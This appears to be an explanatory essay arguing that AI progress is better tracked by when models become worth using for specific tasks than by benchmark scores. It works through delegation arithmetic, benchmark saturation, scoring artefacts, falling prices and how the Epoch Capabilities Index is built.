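# Tracking AI progress by usefulness thresholds rather than benchmark scores

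## What does it mean to track AI by usefulness?

Tracking AI by usefulness means measuring progress by when people first do better with an AI model than without one at a particular task, such as fixing software or drafting a contract. Most reporting on AI progress relies on test scores instead. A company releases a new model and publishes the share of questions the model got right, and readers compare that figure with last year's. Scores are easy to produce and compare, but few people need test questions answered, and a model's score can rise a lot before people have a reason to use the model.

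A *model* is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, that works through a task in many steps. For example, it might open files, run code, read the error message and try again. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

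A benchmark stops being useful for tracking progress once the leading models score near its maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge from history to genetics. GPT-3, the best model when MMLU came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have almost no room left to rise.

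A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this by dividing the gap between the best model's score and the fifth best by the gap's standard error (roughly, how much it would vary by chance). They call the result R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 showed saturation. The index depends on a judgement call, because they compute the error as though each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, to stop the largest tests from dominating. On a 500-question test with the leader at 90% and the fifth model at 86%, the index is about 0.84, which they class as high. Using all 500 questions would lower it to about 0.02. The ranking of benchmarks stays much the same either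 way, so it is safer to call one benchmark more saturated than another than to call either one saturated.

### One bug, five measurements

People use "AI progress" to mean at least five things: ability on tests, usefulness for a task, uplift to a person, adoption, and effect on the economy or on risk. A small job can illustrate the differences. Suppose someone reports that a free software library crashes on an empty file. Somebody has to find the cause and change the code, and then the people who maintain the project have to agree to merge the change into the official version.

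SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of ability at this job. It consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 software projects written in Python, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "flawed". An agent writes a fix, and automated tests determine whether it passes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often wrote such tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject a fix that works in a different way.

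A fix that passes the tests still needs the maintainers' approval. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR is a proposed change, and main is the official version of the code), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem at all. That figure is already adjusted for strict or inconsistent reviewing, because the maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human fixes that the projects had actually accepted. The agents also got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor could read the comments and try again. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind today's, so the exact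 fraction is dated, but the result shows that test scores can substantially overstate how much of an AI's work is usable.

*Uplift* is how much having AI changes what people achieve or how fast they achieve it. An acceptable fix does not guarantee uplift. A maintainer who knows the library by heart might repair the crash in ten minutes but need fifteen to read and test the agent's version, so using the agent would take five minutes longer. METR found a similar effect in early 2025, when open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, although the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. The result can also depend on when uplift is measured. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes educational systems that help students complete tasks in the short term but frequently fail to improve what students retain.

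*Adoption* concerns who uses AI, for what, how much and at what cost. Adoption and uplift can each occur without the other. Developers may use an agent because the company pays for it or because reviewing is less tiring than typing, while a security policy keeps them from using a tool that would save them hours. *Delegation is the AI metric that matters* (Breunig, 2025) proposes splitting adoption into how many people use AI, how often, for what share of their tasks, for which kinds of task, and how much of each task they hand over. A count of users treats a developer who reads every line of an agent's fix the same as a colleague who merges it unread, though only the colleague has handed over the whole task.

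Even wide adoption may change the economy little, for instance if bugs weren't what was delaying the software. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. In evidence published before December 2025, they found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They use "evaluation gap" to mean that tests before release fail to predict a system's real-world utility or risk.

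An AI agent can cause serious harm before it is widely adopted. An agent that can trace a crash to its cause can also look for security flaws that let intruders in, and a single criminal group using it could do a lot of damage.

### Whose threshold?

A *usefulness threshold* is the point at which using a model for a task first becomes better than doing the task without it, after accounting for the time spent checking and the consequences of failures. The threshold depends on the specific task, the user, the price, and the tolerance for error, and a claim like "AI can now code" specifies almost none of these.

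Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, gave an example in One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly*. He wanted to graph digital and film camera sales, but the data was in an old PDF and transcribing it seemed annoying, so he asked AI to do it. GPT-4 had trouble with similar jobs earlier that year, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were nearly flawless. Mollick decided to use AI for such jobs from then on, while still checking the results. The models had crossed a usefulness threshold for him, since a wrong number in a blog post would be only a small embarrassment. A statistician who needed those numbers for a drug trial might have seen the same output and still chosen to transcribe the data by hand.

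Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* uses a similarly personal threshold, counting a task as done only if the author would want to use the result in practice. One task was moving a finished article into the group's publishing software. An AI browser did some of it but handled the footnotes badly. The author gave a 10% chance that AI could do the whole task by the end of 2026, and then only "really slowly". Speed and price matter here because someone has to wait for the work and pay for it. A capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, can miss both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) proposes such an index and acknowledges that it leaves them out.

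Tolerance for error varies even more than price. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until the last fraction of a percent of errors is gone, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate might be transformative. Errors can also make using a model worse than not using one. In *FDE-Gym* (2026), a benchmark on which agents deliver working systems, a score of zero is equivalent to doing nothing, and a system that pays out claims it should have refused can score below zero. The weakest models scored below zero on 60–83% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 79 of 95, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 on 5. An ordinary percentage score would have shown that Haiku was worse than Opus, but not that a buyer would have been better off using no model than using Haiku on most of these tasks.

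There is also the matter of how good is good enough. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to grade the output of 41 models on thousands of text-based job tasks, using a nine-point scale:

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers at or above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Useful, but a person must edit it | not given |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient as delivered | 60% |
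| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

On the same set of answers, AI succeeds at well over half of the tasks or at about a quarter, depending on the score required. These shares don't describe all work, because the researchers had already dropped tasks on which they expected AI to save less than 10% of the time. They set their main threshold at 7 because they wanted to know which tasks AI could do without a person. That is stricter than requiring an answer to be useful, since many answers that scored 5 would presumably have saved someone an afternoon of work.

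### Three proposals for keeping track

The software engineer Steve Newman, writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, proposed tracking AI by milestones, meaning specific real-world achievements clear enough that people can agree whether AI has managed them. He argued that tests are proxies for what people care about, and that a proxy that works for humans may fail for machines. A person who passes the bar exam can probably learn to practise law, but a model can pass by drawing on an enormous amount of text while lacking the memory and steady reasoning that legal practice requires. He also wanted to rule out flukes. A publisher brought out a book by a computer program in 1984, mostly for the novelty, so "first published book by an AI" would have been a worthless milestone.

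Newman's list includes the share of randomly chosen problem reports in open-source projects that AI fixes to the maintainers' satisfaction, which is close to what METR later measured. It also includes completing jobs from a freelance marketplace, standing in for an executive assistant without leaking the employer's secrets to strangers, producing new theorems of publishable difficulty, and cooking a meal in an unfamiliar house. Newman saw that the main problem with the first measure is that once agents can fix a certain kind of bug, they will fix it, and the reports still open will be the ones they can't handle. The success rate could stay flat for years while the agents improved. It can also be hard to judge whether AI has reached a threshold. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that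 year. The author had decided that events had refuted the forecast, but then found the question more ambiguous than it first appeared.

A cost-of-living index tracks the prices of the goods that households buy. *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, by the economist Tyler Cowen on Marginal Revolution, suggests measuring AI progress in a similar way, weighting each use by the time people spend on it or, better, by what they would pay for it. His 2025 basket contained legal advice, homework, travel plans, recipes and a sort of therapy. He expected such an index to show enormous progress since late 2022, more than many tests show, and then a slowdown, because a correct answer to an ordinary legal question can't get much more correct.

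Cowen may well be right about both for that basket. But it doesn't include agents that work for hours on someone's software. *November Inflection* collects accounts from programmers who, by the end of 2025, were describing these agents as a turning point. A new use enters the basket only after people have taken it up, so the index would register a threshold late. To allow for this, Cowen suggests that researchers also estimate what the basket will look like in five years, which he calls more speculative. The index is even less suited to dangerous uses, because one might account for almost none of the time people spend using AI and still matter more than all the other uses combined.

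Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) argues for keeping benchmarks but designing them to answer better questions. It accepts that AI has passed thresholds, such as the "ChatGPT moment", when it could hold a reasonably coherent conversation on almost any topic, and the "Claude Code moment", when it could make a decent attempt at almost any programming task. It proposes guessing which ability will matter next and building a test for it in advance. One candidate is operating ordinary computer programs quickly and reliably, though the post admits that nobody can say how fast or how reliable is enough. It also looks for tests that come closer to whole jobs, because Epoch AI's polling finds that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task. In one existing test, the Remote Labor Index, AI attempts real projects from freelancing platforms and people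 grade the results against human work. In another, an AI agent owns and runs a real café.

Milestones and benchmarks overlap here, since a café managed by AI would fit on Newman's list. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a more helpful distinction, between what benchmark scores can and can't support. The essay accepts benchmarks for roughly ranking models and for checking whether a model can do a particular task yet. It objects to using them to measure the speed of progress or the distance to a goal, as in "halfway to superhuman coding", because ten points at one end of a scale may represent far more progress than ten points at the other. For measuring speed and distance, it prefers usage and willingness to pay, though it concedes that both lag.

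Whether usefulness thresholds improve on a plain score depends first on whether they are real features of progress or just lines that an observer draws across a smooth curve. Mertens and colleagues looked for "crashing waves", in which models go quickly from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. They mostly found "rising tides", with gains spread broadly over short and long tasks. This is decent evidence against sudden jumps on average across many workers and jobs. It is much weaker evidence about one person with one task, because that person still switches at some point from doing the task to handing it over, or never does.

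The value of tracking usefulness thresholds depends partly on whether anyone can detect a crossing in time to act. Test results come early but measure usefulness only indirectly, while adoption and employment figures measure it more directly but come late. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may write useless or harmful rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. AI companies face the same dilemma when their safety policies require precautions at capability thresholds, or set levels of ability, because a precaution does little good if the company detects the crossing only afterwards.

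## Why can a gradual gain in ability make a model suddenly useful?

A model's success rate on a task can be anything from 0 to 100%, but a person who has to get the task done mostly chooses between giving it to the model and doing it by hand. So a small rise in the success rate can change that choice. The success rate needed depends on how long the task takes by hand, how hard the result is to check, and how much harm a missed mistake would do.

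### From ability to a success rate

Researchers who analyse test results often assume that the chance of success depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. The usual formula is the *logistic curve*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

Here p is the chance of success, a is ability, d is difficulty and e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by e. As a − d rises from −2 to 2 in steps of 1, the success rate goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. An extra unit of ability raises the success rate by 23 percentage points when a − d goes from 0 to 1, but by only about one point when it goes from 4 to 5.

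Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers infer it from scores. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fits a version of this formula to 4,605 benchmark scores from 782 models. This version adds a number for each benchmark that sets how steep the curve is, because some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. But even a steep logistic curve has no jump. The rest of the argument depends only on success rising smoothly with ability, so it doesn't matter much if the true curve has a slightly different shape.

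### From a success rate to a decision

Suppose a task takes a person h minutes by hand. Writing the instructions for a model and checking its answer take c minutes, and if the answer is wrong, the person notices and does the whole task by hand. The expected time with AI is then c + (1 − p)h. That is less than h when

p > c/h

For an hour-long task with 15 minutes of prompting and checking, the threshold is a 25% success rate. A model that fails almost three times in four would still save a little time on average, because checking is much quicker than doing the task and catches every failure.

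In practice some failures do get through. Let m be the share of failures that the person misses, and let each one cost L minutes to put right later. The expected time becomes c + (1 − p)((1 − m)h + mL), and using AI pays when

1 − p < (h − c) / ((1 − m)h + mL)

If the person misses 20% of failures and each missed failure wastes a working day of 480 minutes, the right-hand side is 45/144, or about 31%. The model now has to succeed more than about 69% of the time. The table gives the expected minutes for a task that takes 60 minutes by hand.

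| Ability minus difficulty | Success rate | Minutes if the person catches every failure | Minutes if the person misses one failure in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 68 | 142 |
| −1 | 27% | 59 | 120 |
| 0 | 50% | 45 | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 31 | 54 |
| 2 | 88% | 22 | 32 |

The minutes in both columns fall smoothly, and only the best choice changes abruptly. In the last column, one step up from a 50% success rate turns a loss of 27 minutes into a gain of six. That gain is small, so someone who switches to AI at exactly the right moment won't suddenly become far more productive. They might go from never using the model to using it for every task of this kind, but the time they save starts near zero and grows from there.

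The threshold also falls when people get better at checking. If the person misses only 5% of failures instead of 20%, the required success rate drops from 69% to 44%. A model would need to gain a full unit of ability to get from 44% to 69%, so in this example the better check helps as much as a substantially better model. The stricter check could take almost 20 extra minutes before the added time cancelled out the benefit. The threshold rises to about 96% if the person still misses 20% of failures and each missed failure wastes ten working days.

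*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists features of a task that matter in delegation, including how expensive it is to run, how hard the result is to validate, and whether its effects can be undone. The last two correspond roughly to c, m and L. But the rule above leaves out the person's own mistakes. If 5% of the work done by hand also contains an error that loses a day, the threshold falls from 69% to about 58%.

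Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) work out a more general version in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker chooses how likely they are to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking. For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's net benefit is a straight-line function of the probability of delegating. Unless the line is flat, it is highest at one end, so the best choice is to delegate either every time or never. A tiny change in the AI's ability or the worker's checking ability can turn the slope from negative to positive, which switches the best choice from never delegating to always delegating. This jump depends on the function being a straight line. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the delegation probability, they get a middle region where the worker delegates only some of the time.

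In their model, a better AI can also make the results worse. A worker who is bad at checking, and who bears only part of the consequences of failure, may rationally stop doing the task by hand even when the employer would prefer them to continue. To show how to fit the model to data, Huang and colleagues use one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients from chest X-rays. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time per case but got all 14 possible conditions right in 39.5% of cases, against 44.7% alone. They estimate that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The drop in accuracy amounts to two patients, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general, but it illustrates how a tool could cross the usefulness threshold for the person using it before it does for the hospital.

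### Why long tasks make the change sharper

Many tasks have a lot of steps that all need to go right. If each step succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of completing n steps is q to the power n. For 20 steps:

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Going from 95% to 99% would look like a minor gain on a benchmark that tests single steps. On the 20-step task, that gain takes the model from far below the 69% threshold to well above it. The same arithmetic is one reason to expect models to fail more often on longer tasks, which the time horizon is meant to measure.

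The steps of a real task are rarely independent. Suppose a model misreads the instructions on one task in twenty, fails every step of that task, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step succeeds 95% of the time on average, but the model completes 95% of whole tasks instead of the 36% it would complete if errors were independent. Predicting how often a model will complete whole tasks therefore requires knowing whether its errors cluster, as well as how often it fails a step.

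Agents can also notice and repair their own errors, for example by running the code they have just written. Suppose an agent notices 80% of its failed steps and gets one more try at each, with the same 95% chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8%, and its chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%. If it notices only half of its failures, it finishes 59% of the time. Both noticing rates are invented, but they show that an agent can cross a usefulness threshold without getting any better at first attempts.

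Repair works best when failures are easy to notice and undo. A plausible wrong number in a spreadsheet is harder to spot than a crash, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent to the wrong client. Trying again also won't help much if the model failed because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

### Are the jumps just an artefact of scoring?

One objection is that abilities may never jump, and that researchers see jumps only because of how they score the tests. Researchers argued about this for a long time in the debate over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. They suggested that further scaling might bring more.

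In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation, based on the same compounding as in the 20-step task. A model produces an answer one token (such as a word fragment or digit) at a time. If its chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, its chance of getting them all right stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply. Their formula treats the tokens as independent, which they admit is untrue, but its curves look much like the published ones.

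"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the answers of GPT-3-family models on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Performance jumped with model size when only exactly correct answers got credit, but improved smoothly when the score was the number of edits needed to correct each answer. Some of the apparent zeros came from tests that were too short to detect rare successes. For example, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get a five-digit answer right about 3% of the time, so it will more often than not score zero on a 20-question test.

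Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They even created a jump on purpose, using image models whose errors shrank smoothly with size. When they counted an image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the general point as A = P(Z > τ), where A is how often a score Z exceeds a pass mark τ, and A can change sharply even when Z improves smoothly.

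This explains many reported jumps well, but later work found some it doesn't cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them by the probability they gave to the right answer, so near misses earned partial credit. On two multiple-choice exams, performance still began to improve only after the models' error at predicting text fell below a certain level.

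In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of different random starting points. In one experiment, the models had to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could do it and one that mostly couldn't. As models got bigger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average over all the runs rose more smoothly. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score. So a particular model may either have an ability or lack it, while the probability that training produces the ability changes gradually. Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the evidence comes from small models and partly reset ones.

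*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

Usefulness thresholds don't depend on how that gets settled. Suppose a model adds up some invoices and gets four of the five digits in the total right. A score based on how many digits need correcting would give it most of the credit, which is reasonable for tracking its arithmetic, but the bookkeeper still has a wrong total. Exact-match scoring exaggerates how suddenly the model learned to add, but it correctly shows when the bookkeeper can use the answer. The Epoch AI writer had a similar standard, and an article that was only partly transferred and had bad footnotes didn't meet it.

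Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no study measuring whether human judgement has sharp thresholds. The delegation rule is a reason to expect sharp thresholds in people's choices, whether or not their judgements have them.

But an all-or-nothing test measures usefulness accurately only if its pass mark matches the user's. Plenty of imperfect work is easy to fix. In the hour-long example, if every failed answer needed 15 minutes of repair instead of an hour of rework, the model would save time even if it never got the task completely right, since prompting, checking and repairing would take 30 minutes in total. For work like that, partial credit measures usefulness better. Continuous scores are also better for forecasting, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, because an all-or-nothing score can stay at zero while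 the underlying ability improves.

### Falling prices

A model can also cross the threshold without improving at all, if it gets cheaper. Let k be the price of one attempt and w the value of a minute of the person's time. If the person catches every failure, using AI pays when

k < w(ph − c)

In the hour-long example, a model with a 50% success rate saves 15 minutes. If the person's time is worth a dollar a minute, an attempt has to cost less than $15 to be worth making. At $40 an attempt, the model would not be worth using even though it saves time.

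Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $40 attempt would cost less than $15 in under five months. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question. The price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models have only just reached it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. So a task that models can barely do today, and only at far too high a price, may soon become affordable.

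Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell five to ten times a year, according to Zhu's summary of earlier work. Zhu finds that, at constant quality, the list price per token fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, which is closer to what someone with a particular task wants to know. Zhu's per-task figures also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for their performance, and Zhu acknowledges that these figures can't test the 13-fold estimate. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. I trust the direction of the price change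 more than the exact rate, particularly for long jobs that don't resemble exam questions.

A cheaper model doesn't reduce the time a person spends checking its work, so even a free model would need a success rate above c/h. Low prices can help indirectly, because users can afford more attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and an automatic test can reliably pick out a correct answer, four independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer 76% of the time. This works for software with good tests, but much less well for a legal brief.

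### When do many thresholds make a visible jump?

Total usage can rise smoothly even if each user switches abruptly, because people switch at different times. Suppose two people use the same model for the same task, and each spends 15 minutes prompting it and checking its work, without missing any failures. If one could do the task by hand in 20 minutes, the model must succeed 75% of the time to be worth using. If the other would take three hours, it must succeed only 8% of the time, although someone that slow may also be worse at spotting mistakes.

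Suppose the threshold of ability at which AI becomes worth using follows a bell curve across tasks, with a standard deviation of two units. When models gain one unit of ability in the middle of that range, AI becomes worth using for about 20% of the tasks. If the standard deviation were a quarter of a unit, the same gain would make it worth using for 95% of them. Adoption would grow steadily in the first case and surge in the second. The "rising tides" that Mertens and colleagues found are what we would expect if thresholds are widely spread.

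Thresholds can cluster when many tasks depend on the same missing skill. Zhao and colleagues give an example with MMLU, a general knowledge test. They partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did at least about as well as random guessing. Copies that couldn't use the format failed questions on history and genetics alike. Operating a web browser might be a similar skill at work, since an agent that can't do it will fail at booking travel and filing expenses, however well it understands both.

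A release can also move many people past their thresholds together, since a new model usually reaches a large number of users at once. Falls in price can have the same effect. Zhu found that half of the fall in the quality-adjusted price index came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheaper or more capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the market. The prices of models already on sale barely moved in those months, and from January to July 2026 the index didn't fall at all. People waiting for a lower price would have seen little change for months, and then many could have found AI worth using in the same month.

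## What do benchmark scores and capability indexes tell us?

The best argument for benchmark scores is that they can show a model's ability growing before anyone's work has changed. If a model's success rate on a job rises from 12% to 27%, its benchmark score would go up, but a usefulness threshold would not register the change, because many of the people who do that job would still have no reason to use the model.

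Scores are also quick and cheap to produce. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 3 September, the day OpenAI released the model. Running the company's main set of nine tests on the model cost $3,013, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. To test whether people get more done with AI, researchers have to recruit participants and watch them work, and the model may be out of date before the results are in.

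A single benchmark can compare only models that have been tested on it, and only over a limited range of ability. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. A capability index avoids these limits by combining scores from many benchmarks of different difficulty.

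### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI compares it to chess ratings, where puzzles have ratings as well as players, so a player's results on puzzles show how strong the player is. The formula is the logistic curve from the previous section with a slope added:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise around the 50% point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, in which models have to write working code in a few attempts, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

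| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The second model is ten points ahead of the first in both columns, but that lead corresponds to a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see a much bigger advance than someone who followed only WeirdML.

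In practice Epoch AI knows the scores and has to infer the capabilities from them. Suppose the first model has only a WeirdML score, 39%, and the second has only an ARC-AGI score, 72%. Solving the formula for C gives capabilities of about 139.8 and 149.9, so we can compare the models even though they have no test in common. This works only if we already know the difficulty and slope of both benchmarks, which we get from other models tested on both.

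So Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the available scores. The December 2025 version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current version also gives a range of plausible values for each model, and it includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

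One number per model is a simplification, but it predicts scores fairly well. In the December 2025 version, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. This is weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were concentrating on different abilities.

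### The leaders and the trend

*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, ranked GPT-6 Astra first in autumn 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, gives the record as 174.

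The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without this feature, the highest score rose by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI calculated both rates from data of 1 September 2026. Extending the faster trend to mid-November gives a score of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The new record is at the very top of that interval. Some of the gap between the record and the forecast may not be progress, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive, which can change old scores slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had 161 points in the September data and 162 in Lee's comparison.

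*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already looked for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when progress went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on the scale then in use. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling the researchers had chosen as their cutoff. They also tested the method on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but when the data contained no change, it still reported a doubling 38% of the time on average. With that many false alarms, the method is useful for deciding where to look more closely, and the researchers recommend it only for that.

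Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results that were left out of the fit. Three measures showed acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. For these, two separate straight lines predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models after a one-off jump. The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed one.

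### The vertical axis

The vertical axis of an ECI chart has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore has to choose where zero is and how big a point is, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

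In the December 2025 paper, the same two models scored 1.81 and 2.65. GPT-5 is 15% higher on the new scale and 46% higher on the old one, but neither percentage measures how much more capable it is. "Twice as capable" has no meaning until someone specifies the quantity being compared, such as tasks finished or hours saved. Epoch AI agrees that the scores are meaningless by themselves but maintains that the gaps between them are meaningful, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

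The claim that equal steps on a capability index represent equal gains in ability is hard to defend, because the equal spacing comes from the choice of a logistic curve. Suppose the best model's score rises from 140 to 154 to 168 over two years. If we replace every score C with 2^(C/14), those scores become 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, and steady progress becomes ability that doubles every year. Both scales rank all models in the same order and, with the formula rewritten to match, predict exactly the same test scores, so no test result could tell us which is right.

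A sudden change in the pace of progress still shows up even if we relabel the scale smoothly. If progress jumps from 6 to 14 points a year, the relabelling multiplies the rates just before and just after the jump by the same factor, so the second is still 2.3 times the first. Relative rates on a fixed scale can therefore be informative, at least when they are close together in time. Comparing the pace in 2023 with the pace in 2026 is much less reliable, because a relabelling could stretch one end of the scale and squash the other.

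This defence assumes that the kinds of tests in use didn't change at the same time. If many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived along with the reasoning models, "general capability" would have come to mean more of what those models do best. The line would then bend upwards even if ability across all tasks had grown at a steady rate. The agreement between three measures doesn't rule this out, since all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The evidence for an acceleration is good in those fields but thin for AI in general.

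The choice of benchmarks also affects how models rank. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1, whereas Epoch AI ranked Astra above both. The way questions are grouped into benchmarks can matter too, because under the December 2025 method, splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give its questions about twice the weight.

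Narrower indexes may be a better guide for a particular job. Lee reports separate values for mathematics, where Astra set a record of 170, and for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis also put Fable 5.1 ahead on its index for coding agents, by 70 to 67, although the two organisations disagreed about which model was better overall. A programmer might still have preferred Astra, which matched the older Claude Fable 5 on the coding agent index at less than half the cost per task.

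### Problems an index inherits from its tests

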